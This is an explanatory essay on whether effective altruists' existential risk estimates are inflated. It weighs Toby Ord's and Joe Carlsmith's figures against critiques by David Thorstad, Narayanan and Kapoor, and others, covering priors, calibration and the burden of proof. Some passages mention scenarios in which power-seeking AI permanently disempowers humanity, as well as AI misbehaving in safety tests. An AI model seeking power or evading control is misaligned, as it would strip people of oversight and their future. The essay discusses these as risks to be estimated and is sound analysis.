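# How effective altruists have defended their existential risk estimates against the charge of inflation

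## The risk figures and the charge that they are inflated

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. It took its name in 2011 and first became known for promoting cheap, well-tested health charities, such as those that prevent malaria. A growing share of its money and attention has since gone to existential risk. Open Philanthropy, the movement's major funder, raised its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022, according to Pierson and Gibert in *#18 David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of their bioethics podcast. Whether that shift makes sense depends partly on how likely the catastrophes are. Researchers in the movement have published estimates, which several critics think are far too high.

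An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and counts three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape. A plague that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe from a stated cause over a stated period.

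Nobody can calculate these probabilities from past cases, because humanity has not yet suffered an existential catastrophe. Each is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A prior is the credence that person held before considering the evidence under discussion. People take even small credences seriously because of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 600 chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of about 13 million lives.

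### Ord's figures and Carlsmith's

Ord, then a research fellow at Oxford, published the best-known set of numbers in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the total risk over the next 100 years at 1 in 6, and Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) brought that figure to a general readership in the month the book came out. Beneath the total are separate figures for each cause. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, went through many of them for other effective altruists. The main ones are these:

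| Cause | Ord's figure for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks (dystopias, nanotechnology and a few more) | 1 in 50 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
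| **All causes** | **1 in 6** |

If the causes are independent, these entries combine to about 18%, which is close enough to 1 in 6 given the rounding. More than half of that comes from AI. Without AI, the rest combine to about 9%, nearly all of it from engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories. Climate change, nuclear war, other environmental damage and natural pandemics together contribute roughly 0.3%. So if a critic showed that Ord's climate figure was ten times too high, the criticism would be fair, but correcting the figure would barely change the total.

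Ord asked readers not to treat his numbers as "completely objective". He offered them as a guide to the right order of magnitude and added that each could easily be three times higher or lower. MichaelA, who admired the book, found even that margin surprisingly narrow for the subject. He was also unsure whether the AI estimate covers only systems that seize power against their makers' wishes, or also systems that obey a malicious owner, or a gradual shift of control from people to machines. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI already allows for the effort humanity is likely to put into making AI safe, so his figure for a world without that effort would presumably be higher.

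People who repeat Ord's figures often accidentally make his claims look stronger than they were. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) presents the figures as probabilities of human extinction, although Ord's definition also includes collapse and dystopia (for natural pandemics, he thinks most of the remaining risk lies in permanent collapse). Others give the end date as 2100, about twenty years too early.

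The second figure comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a long report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. It covers one kind of scenario, in which AI systems with faulty objectives seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith used a six-premise argument to estimate the probability of this at about 5% by 2070, then raised it to above 10% in a note added in May 2022. He called his credences "rough" and the overall estimate "highly-unstable", and its doubling within about a year supports that description. His revised figure is, if anything, more alarming than Ord's, because he used Ord's definition of existential catastrophe but considered a period half as long and a scenario narrower than AI risk in general.

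Ord (2024) judged in *The Precipice revisited* that the risk from climate change was falling, because of progress on emissions and a better understanding of how strongly the climate responds to them. He also thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Neither risk is a large enough part of his total estimate to change it much.

### The critics

The leading critic is David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. In 2020 he took a three-year research post at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for philosophers, economists and psychologists studying how to do the most good. He told Pierson and Gibert that his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, or the most important one. He is himself a consequentialist, meaning that he judges actions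 by their outcomes, and he does not object to counting future people. He mostly disputes longtermists' factual assumptions.

Thorstad's former employer, the Global Priorities Institute, relied considerably on the movement's money. Open Philanthropy's grant page for the institute lists about $3.1 million from 2018, given as support for effective altruism, and links to awards of about $3.3 million each in 2020 and 2021. The funder later gave two more grants totalling $3.1 million as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, which brought the total to about $12.8 million. Open Philanthropy, which published Carlsmith's report, thus helped to pay for the job Thorstad held when he began to criticise the report. The institute closed at the end of July 2025.

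Thorstad argues against the risk figures mainly on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, in a series called "Exaggerating the risks". After an introduction, Parts 2 to 5 cover climate change and Parts 6 to 8 cover Carlsmith's report. Part 9 begins the posts on biological risk, and *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad 2023) discusses Ord's chapter on pandemics. The reason he gave Pierson and Gibert for why so little of this has appeared in journals is also a complaint about how the movement does research: the people he is answering have mostly put their arguments in trade books, reports and forum posts, and journal editors do not want replies to those.

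Thorstad uses the phrase "regression to the inscrutable" for a pattern that runs through the series. As scientists examine asteroids, climate change or nuclear war and find that none is likely to end humanity, effective altruists shift their concern to the risks that are hardest to study. Pierson and Gibert suggested to him that this might be reasonable, since any remaining risk must come from causes that nobody has been able to rule out. Thorstad agreed that if the total risk is high, it must come from the inscrutable causes. But he sees no independent reason to think the total is high, so he thinks the estimate should fall each time a feared risk is found unlikely to end humanity.

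Fodor (2020) reviewed *The Precipice* and argued that Ord greatly overestimates the risks from AI and engineered pandemics, partly by neglecting how medicine advances alongside the means of attack. Thorstad cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who were writing about bioterrorism rather than Ord, and who called it a myth that synthetic biology could be used to design radically new pathogens. Effective altruists also debate the estimates among themselves, as in a June 2026 forum post titled "Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?"

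### The charge as two premises

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, gives the charge its clearest form. He has several longtermist claims in view, including the claim that AI and biological threats pose a significant existential risk in the near term. About each he asserts two things:

1. **Antecedent implausibility.** The claim is not very plausible before one looks at the arguments for it.
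2. **Insufficient evidence.** The arguments offered for it are too weak to establish it.

The first premise implies a low prior, and the second implies that the arguments should not move anyone far from it. So credence in the claim should stay low, and a published figure of 1 in 6 or 1 in 10 is inflated.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises work together. Evidence changes a credence according to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

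$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, which is odds of 1 to 29. To reach that figure, a reader who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 345. A reader who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs about 34, and one who starts at 1 in 100 needs about 3.4. These priors are only illustrative, but two readers with different priors could agree completely about the strength of Ord's evidence and still disagree about whether his figure is reasonable.

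Thorstad thinks this is more or less what happens. He told Pierson and Gibert that he and effective altruists usually agree within an hour of talking that there is not much evidence for the claims in dispute. After that, "all of the disagreement is about priors". He finds the claims crazy, effective altruists find them plausible, and neither side has further reasons to offer. His 2023 post closes with the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he said that by "extraordinary" he just means implausible.

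This is a weakness in the first premise. If the premise rested only on Thorstad's sense of what is crazy, an effective altruist who didn't share that sense would have no reason to accept it. But when pressed, he also gives reasons that other people can check. Many species last for millions of years, and he can name only one mammal species that disease has wiped out, a rat on Christmas Island. The risks that looked most threatening at first, including nuclear war, also turned out on inspection to be very unlikely to kill everyone.

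These reasons concern extinction, though. Thorstad says he usually sets aside other forms of existential catastrophe, partly because including them makes his models unmanageable. Ord's estimates also cover outcomes such as a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, and the survival record of mammals has little bearing on whether such a regime could last forever. Some of their disagreement may come from this mismatch, but it is hard to say how much.

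Thorstad is reluctant to give a number, but has said that if he had to, he would put it a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's. Pierson and Gibert restated this to him as 1 in 600. Ord's margin of error is far too small to cover the difference. If every entry in his table were divided by three, the total would still be about 6%, more than thirty times as high as 1 in 600.

The second premise concerns only the arguments that people have *offered*. Thorstad reports that when he asks for a detailed account of how a pandemic could end humanity, some effective altruists decline because they say the details would be dangerous to share. If they do have good unpublished reasons, their own credence could be justified. The charge could still hold for everyone else, since people who have seen only the published arguments can hardly be asked to take the rest on trust.

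### Insincerity and overstated value

The charge in "Exaggerating the risks" does not require that forecasters disbelieve their own figures, though the title might suggest it. Thorstad described to Pierson and Gibert a standard way of thinking about forecasts, in which a prediction mixes some signal of the truth with random noise and the systematic bias of the forecaster's community. When the question is very hard, the signal is faint, and people who read the same forums and talk mainly to one another can sincerely arrive at figures that are far too high. Thorstad is sometimes more critical of individuals. In his post on pandemics, he accuses Ord of using details about the Soviet bioweapons programme selectively, because Ord leaves out how far the programme fell short of its goals. But a writer can leave this out and still believe what he writes.

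People also confuse the charge that the risk estimates are inflated with the claim that longtermists have overstated the value of reducing existential risk. Thorstad makes the latter claim in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a separate blog series adapted from a journal article. One alleged mistake is to calculate the benefit of reducing risk over a billion years and then defend the project as feasible by pointing to how easily people could reduce risk in this century.

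The two criticisms are independent, and in one respect they pull in opposite directions. Suppose that every century carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is then

$$\frac{1-r}{r}$$

If the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, getting humanity through the present century saves an expected five further centuries, compared with 599 if the risk is 1 in 600. A higher risk therefore makes surviving this century less valuable, unless the risk later falls steeply and stays low (the "time of perils" hypothesis). So someone who accepts Ord's 1 in 6 has more reason to worry about this argument than someone who thinks it is too high. Thorstad's best-known journal articles on existential risk are about the value of reducing it, so refuting one of them would not show that any of Ord's probabilities is right.

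### What would answer the charge

Defenders of the figures have replied in very different ways. A reply may do any of four things:

- (a) give evidence for the figure;
- (b) rebut the critic's evidence against it;
- (c) dispute the standard to which the critic holds it;
- (d) argue that the practical conclusion holds even at a lower figure.

The first two kinds of answer may fail, but they do address the charge, because each disputes one of its premises. Offering evidence for the figure disputes the second premise, which is that such evidence is missing. Thorstad himself asks for extended, rigorous argument for the claims he has questioned. Rebutting the critic's evidence weakens the first premise. If someone showed that the survival record of other mammals is a poor guide to a species that builds its own pathogens, the case for a very low prior would lose one of its main supports.

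Disputing the standard is only a partial defense. If optimists and pessimists owed each other equally good arguments, and nobody could treat a low figure as the default, Thorstad could no longer reject 1 in 6 simply by pointing out that the case for it is thin. But 1 in 6 would still need support, as would 1 in 60 and 1 in 600, and choosing among them would mean going back to (a) or (b).

The last kind of reply, however good, does not rebut the charge of inflation. If the true risk of extinction were Pierson and Gibert's 1 in 600, the expected loss of 13 million living people would be ample reason for governments to spend much more on prevention, but Ord's 1 in 6 would still be a hundred times too high. That error would hardly matter for some decisions, but it would matter to a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. It would also matter for Ord's own purpose, which was to work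 out which risks deserve the most effort.

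## The reply that the figures are honest personal probabilities

The mildest defence of Ord's numbers is that he offered them only as his own opinion. On this view, anyone who demands proof of 1 in 6 has mistaken one informed person's belief for a scientific finding. Ord made roughly this point himself the month his book came out, when Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) asked him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* how seriously people should take the total.

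Toby Ord said that *The Precipice* contains two sorts of number. Some come from scientists, such as the probability that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next hundred years, and he was happy to stand by those. The figures in his risk table are "my own subjective estimates". He included them because he thought it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on these risks and describe them only in words, when "serious" might mean one in a million or something far higher. He did not expect the couple of pages he spends explaining each risk to compel readers to accept his figure.

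Ord's allowance for humanity's efforts covers all the risks, not only AI. He would put the total at about 1 in 3 if people carried on mostly ignoring the risks, but he expects near misses and other obvious signs of danger to prompt efforts that roughly halve it. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove in time. So a defender can call 1 in 6 the restrained version of the estimate. But the halving is also a guess, and it makes the figure awkward to use. A government deciding whether to act wants to compare the risk if it acts with the risk if it doesn't, and 1 in 6 is neither. Ord partly conceded this when he said that perhaps 1 in 3 should be the headline, but he kept 1 in 6 because "business as usual" is hard to define.

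### Sincere, coherent, calibrated, supported

A credence can have four virtues that are easy to confuse. First, it is *sincere* if the person believes the claim to that degree and would act accordingly. Second, it is *coherent* with the person's other credences if together they obey the laws of probability. Ord gets his 1 in 10 for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that humanity builds something more intelligent than itself this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. These figures are coherent, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But coherence is a weak test, because someone who replaced the 20% with 0.2% would pass it too, and would get 1 in 1,000.

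*Calibration* is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. If a person is calibrated, about one in ten of the things they give 10% will happen. Finally, a credence is *supported* if the person started from a reasonable prior and had strong enough evidence to get from there to the figure. A forecaster can be calibrated without any support. Suppose someone answers a hundred yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and claims to be 50% sure of each answer. About half the answers will be right, so the person is very well calibrated despite knowing nothing about the questions.

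Ord's caveats are good evidence that he is sincere, and his figures are coherent to within rounding. Thorstad denies neither point, but both of his premises are about how well the figures are supported, so Ord's sincerity does not answer them.

A defender could answer the charge by adopting a strictly subjective view of probability, on which a credence only has to be coherent and so can't be "inflated". Ord can't use this defence, because he told Wiblin and colleagues that people should take "a realistic stance on everything". He imagines someone far better informed than anyone alive assigning a chance to an AI catastrophe. His own figure is an estimate of that chance, so it can be badly wrong.

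Ord thinks the better-informed answer could lie anywhere in a broad range, and he takes the average, which depends heavily on the top of the range. A person who thinks the informed answer is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% has a credence of about 10%, the same as someone who is certain it is 10%. The average is the right number for decisions based on expected value, but much of a 1 in 10 estimate can come from being unable to rule out a high risk. When Koehler suggested to Ord that he gives his highest figures to the risks with the least precedent, Ord agreed that there was a strong connection. Thorstad's complaint about regression to the inscrutable is about the same pattern, and whether the pattern is reasonable doesn't depend on whether the estimates are sincere.

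### The case that nobody can derive such a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think the problem extends beyond any particular figure. They object to governments relying on forecasts of AI catastrophe, though not to people making them as an academic exercise or companies using them privately. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification, and that a forecaster's honest hunch doesn't provide one. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

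One basis for a probability estimate is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed using the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main things in doubt.

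A probability can also be deduced from a reliable theory. This more or less works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often larger, unobserved impacts occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help researchers work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match humans by estimating how much computation a human brain performs, but Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these predictions far shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates. Even with a correct date, researchers would still not know how likely humans are to lose control of AI.

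The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think it lets forecasters avoid explaining their estimates, even though an explanation is still needed. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the upper quartile of AI experts' estimates and the lower quartile of expert forecasters' estimates differed by at least a factor of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor were also unimpressed by the participants' written reasons, one of which was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

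Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters probably overestimate the risk. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who work on AI safety can signal commitment by giving a high figure, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. These are reasonable suspicions, though Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want restrictions should have to justify them. They also say that forecasters with a wide range of uncertainty have an incentive to report the high end of it, because scoring rules severely penalize underestimates of rare events. But a forecaster who reports the average of the range, as Ord does, is not exaggerating.

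If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument counts against low figures as well as high ones. Nobody could derive Pierson and Gibert's 1 in 600 by induction or deduction either. Narayanan and Kapoor don't entirely follow their own rule, because they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a comparison of probabilities. A reader objected in the comments that uncertainty ought to apply in both directions.

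### Two defences of putting numbers on unique events

Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor soon afterwards. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has a stake in the practice. She mainly argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers make them in words that others misread. She cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers gave very different meanings to phrases that express probability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and she asks what range of probabilities they mean by the word.

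In her main illustration, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the existential risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because the possibility of an attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake happens to support her, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

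Hickman also denies that forecasters need a clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while some newspapers and magazines were still publishing articles that predicted no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasters making sense of confusing evidence, but the outcome was known within three months. Hickman claims less about existential risk. She says that the details of the distribution of estimates are "less important" than identifying the precursors of catastrophe, which does little to defend any particular estimate.

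The blogger Scott Alexander defends the use of personal probabilities in general in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander 2024). A frequentist takes a probability to be a long-run frequency, such as the share of white balls drawn from an urn, and so has trouble with events that can happen only once. Alexander answers that people already call such events "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and that percentages serve the same purpose with finer gradations. A space agency, for example, might plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 than for a 25% chance. He also points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters whose 17% predictions come true about 17% of the time. He sees no reason to avoid calling a number a probability if it behaves like one in every useful way.

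Alexander argues persuasively that people can give probabilities for unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that they largely agree. They object to the lack of justification for these particular numbers. Alexander's essay helps explain why this is a separate issue by comparing a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, although the speaker's knowledge differs enormously. A listener therefore can't tell from a probability alone how much evidence lies behind it, and Alexander advises anyone who wants to know to ask. Thorstad has asked about the evidence behind the existential risk estimates, and he thinks the answers offer little support for them.

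Alexander thinks that, with no knowledge at all, the right probability that AI can destroy the world would be 50%. The podcasters Chugg and Masrani attack his use of 50% in *Contra Scott Alexander on probability*. The figure also has an obvious problem: a person who was equally ignorant about AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war could not give each a 50% chance of being the thing that ends humanity, because the total would be 150%. But this matters little, since Alexander agrees that people do know things. Most technologies don't destroy the world, and he says that this alone should give people "a low prior". That is close to Thorstad's first premise. Alexander's own figure for AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20%. If his low prior were 1%, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 to reach 20%, and he doesn't try to supply it in his essay.

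### Can a track record vouch for the figures?

Forecasters sometimes earn trust without explaining themselves, simply by being right. The trouble with existential risk is how little anyone learns from a good outcome. Suppose that one person puts the risk for the coming century at 1 in 6 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and the century passes safely. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower figure is

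$$\frac{0.999}{0.833} \approx 1.2$$

After one century without a catastrophe, an observer who began evenly divided between the two estimates would be about 55% confident in the lower one. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 in its favour would take thirteen such centuries. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by about 167 to 1, but there might be no survivors to use that evidence.

A long record can help in estimating a risk. Ord points out that humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 2 in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower. But almost all of his 1 in 6 estimate comes from human activity, and the technologies he fears most are recent or don't exist yet.

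The alternative is to judge forecasters on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this can work for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event gets 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It would take on the order of a trillion with the Brier score, which uses the squared error. They conclude that this kind of overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable".

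That claim is too strong. The totals are so large partly because the two forecasters being compared answer different questions, so luck affects their scores more than the small difference in skill does. If both answer the same questions, only about 100,000 are needed to tell them apart with the logarithmic score, of which roughly 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1%. Few forecasters will ever answer that many questions about rare events, but a large project could.

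Even a proven skill at forecasting rare events might not carry over to existential risk. *Probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should trust long-range forecasts from good short-range forecasters only if they can explain why the skill would transfer. In its main analogy, a poker player who knows the rules and what is in the deck should calculate the odds of an opponent's hand, but someone who has never heard of a card game should find out what is going on before assigning any probabilities. The essay suggests that people thinking about the far future may be closer to the person who has never heard of a card game.

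Hickman suggests trusting people who have been right about the pace of AI progress. Their record is relevant to one part of Ord's estimate for AI, the 50% chance that humanity builds something more intelligent than itself. But even if that were certain, his overall figure would only double, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5. A disagreement by a factor of 100 must therefore be mostly about the other part, the 20% chance that humanity then loses control for good. Forecasts of how AI systems misbehave in safety tests would be more relevant to that, though misbehaving in a test is still far from taking permanent control of the future.

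### Better methods

Researchers who study existential risk have argued among themselves about how to produce these numbers. In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They judged the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. They found no single best method, but criticised the existential risk community for often repeating claims based on poor versions of each method when better ones exist.

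Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, answered that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. Better numbers take more work, and decision-makers only sometimes need them. Baum also split the probability of an existential catastrophe into two parts:

$$P_{EC} = P_1 \times P_2$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, and $P_2$ is the probability that the event is severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, and 1 in 100 such wars led to permanent collapse, the existential risk would be 1 in 1,000. Critics who see only the last figure can't tell which probability to dispute. Estimates also differ in how severe an event must be to count. Baum followed Beard and colleagues in counting any collapse of civilisation, whereas Ord counts only permanent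 ones, so their figures for the same war would not be comparable.

Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted in their rejoinder, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use. But they thought the field could easily improve on both, which implies that it was doing rather badly. Both sides argue about how to make published probabilities better, which only makes sense if some are better than others. So neither side treats these figures as private opinions that outsiders have no business criticising.

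*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each published probability of AI doom as an individual's subjective assessment, with no standard method behind it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes that assessors write down their priors when they use detailed probability models, and that they revise their estimates through a process based on the Delphi technique, in which experts see one another's answers and reconsider their own. This could help in the dispute over Ord's figures by showing whether people disagree about the evidence or only started from different priors. Agreement at the end would be less informative, since the assessors might share a bias.

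### Why Thorstad leaves numbers out of his papers

Thorstad, a critic of the estimates, explained when he gives probabilities of his own in an exchange with the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell on the Effective Altruism Forum, beneath his post on the two premises. When he writes for effective altruists, he tries to be as precise as he can about how plausible he finds things. In academic papers he doesn't state his credences, because he doesn't think the arguments in a paper are enough to establish a particular number. Referees would make him remove the number or would reject the paper. Even if he ended a paper by giving some longtermist hypothesis a probability as low as $10^{-100}$, he says, people would rightly object that he hadn't supported it. He prefers to call the arguments inconclusive and let readers decide how badly they fare.

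Thorstad added that most of his academic readers are even more sceptical than he is, and that journals usually reject his papers because referees or editors think the views he criticises are too weak to deserve a reply. He wrote in one draft that the value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical" under many assumptions, and strengthened the wording after a referee complained that it was too generous. So academic norms don't always make authors more cautious, and a referee may influence an author's wording.

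Ord says that his book doesn't compel readers to accept his numbers, and Thorstad likewise says that his papers don't establish his own. They disagree about whether to publish such estimates anyway.

Chappell makes a general argument for publishing such estimates in his essay *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think*, which is mostly about donations to help shrimp. He argues that people have to make trade-offs, and that those who refuse to use numbers end up following their gut feelings and giving no weight to anything without emotional appeal. He thinks even a rough estimate is better than that. In his exchange with Thorstad, he extended the argument to existential risk, saying that if Thorstad meant nobody should assign probabilities to these claims, the effect would be to give them zero weight.

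Two readers of the essay raised good objections. One, who writes as titotal, said that quantified analyses are often just vibes with a number attached. Chappell agreed that people shouldn't trust numbers blindly and accepted that they might discount a poorly supported estimate. Another reader pointed out that a person can suspend judgement about the overall consequences of an action and decide on other grounds, such as a different moral view.

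Chappell is right that a donor who ignores a risk because it is hard to measure has treated it as zero. But Thorstad is writing a journal article, not allocating money, and he does give a rough figure above zero when pressed. Hickman's complaint about vague words is a stronger objection to him. "Inconclusive" could describe a hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 3 or of $10^{-100}$, and a reader trying to make a decision needs to know which. Neither objection favours Ord's figure over a lower one, because someone who puts the risk at 1 in 600 has also quantified it.

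### How readers take the numbers

Even people close to Ord drop his caveats. In the introduction to their interview with him, Wiblin and colleagues gave his estimate as "a 1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century". Later in the interview, Ord said that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk", because even a hostile AI might keep humans around. AI accounts for more than half of his total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also presents the figure as a probability of extinction by 2100, and states his rough guess to three significant figures, as "about one in six (16.7%)".

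People who know the caveats can also be swayed by numbers. MichaelA, who thought Ord had understated his uncertainty, wrote that just learning Ord's views moved his own "quite significantly" towards them. Policymakers, by contrast, may not know what to make of a number. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word. In their view, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

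Hickman would say that words are worse, and for communicating a belief she is probably right. But people don't quote Ord's figure only to report what he believes. Alexander acknowledges this when he says that citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% for an AI catastrophe is like saying that climatologists believe in global warming, because it directs listeners to an expert's arguments and gives them some reason to expect those arguments to be good. That is a fair account of why people cite experts, but it makes the number's authority depend on what listeners find when they look up the arguments. The climatologists' belief rests on a vast body of published research, whereas Ord supports his figure for a given risk with a few pages that, as he says himself, don't compel anyone to accept it.

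## The reply that the burden of proof lies on optimists

Some people who share Ord's worries reply that he never had to prove his figures. They think people who believe humanity is safe must prove it, and that the worried position stands until they do. Thorstad instead places the burden of proof on whoever claims the risk is high, and counts the risk as low until they meet it.

"Burden of proof" means at least three different things in this dispute, which the example of a new cancer drug can illustrate. A company that wants doctors to believe its drug works has to give them reasons. This is a burden of *argument*, and it falls on whoever is trying to persuade. Doctors should also doubt that the drug works before they see any data, because most substances don't cure cancer. This doubt is a *prior*, and it would be the same if the company said nothing. Finally, regulators make the company show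 that the drug is safe before selling it. This is a burden of *safety*, and it falls on the company because its drug could harm other people. The regulators' rule doesn't imply that an untested drug has, for example, a 10% chance of being deadly.

Both sides of the debate about existential risk tend to establish one of these and then claim another.

### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics (Part 6)*, adopts Carl Sagan's standard that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He applies it to the claim that humanity currently faces very high existential risk, among others. He says it isn't enough to show that such a claim is physically possible, that current evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few suggestive considerations support it.

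Neither of his two detailed examples concerns existential risk. The economist Robin Hanson dismissed honest mistakes as an explanation for UFO sightings with almost no argument, then gave substantial weight to the idea that some sightings involve amazing devices built by secret groups, on Earth or beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claimed that the Bank of Japan's policies had cost Japan trillions of dollars, a figure that even the economics blogger he had relied on thought was too high.

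The UFO example works well because people have long misperceived things and blamed witches, ghosts or Bigfoot, which is a good reason to give aliens a low prior. Thorstad offers no comparable reason in this post for giving a low prior to high existential risk. He begins by saying that most observers *regard* the movement's claims as extraordinary, and ends by saying that extraordinary claims *are* unlikely. If most people find a claim bizarre, its supporters have a heavy burden of argument because they have many people to persuade. But the claim deserves a low prior only if those people have good reasons to find it bizarre.

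He supplies a reason in his later post on the two premises. People could make countless strong claims about the long-term future, and most of these claims exclude one another, so nearly all of them must have tiny probabilities. By default, then, a strong claim gets a trivial probability, and anyone who wants to give it more needs an argument. (He calls the practice of inventing ever more such claims the "naming game".)

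The mathematics is right, since at most 100 mutually exclusive claims can have a probability of 1% each. But how much this lowers the probability of a particular claim depends on how specific the claim is. Thorstad's main example is the time of perils hypothesis, and his version makes four assertions: risk is now roughly 10–20% per century, it will start falling steeply within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. If each of the last three had a 10% chance given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be at most 1 in 1,000. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 depends only on the assertion about current risk. So Thorstad's argument from rival claims weakens the hypothesis that makes reducing risk astronomically valuable much more than it weakens the risk estimates.

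### Whose priors are justified by default?

Chappell replied beneath that post that reasonable people can disagree about which claims are implausible. He says Thorstad is "just stacking the deck" if he assumes that his own priors are justified by default while his opponents' are unjustified until they produce an extensive argument. He would rather both sides moved to neutral ground, where anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer some argument. He also finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions extreme, and reads him as assuming, for example, that humans could not possibly settle other star systems within two thousand years.

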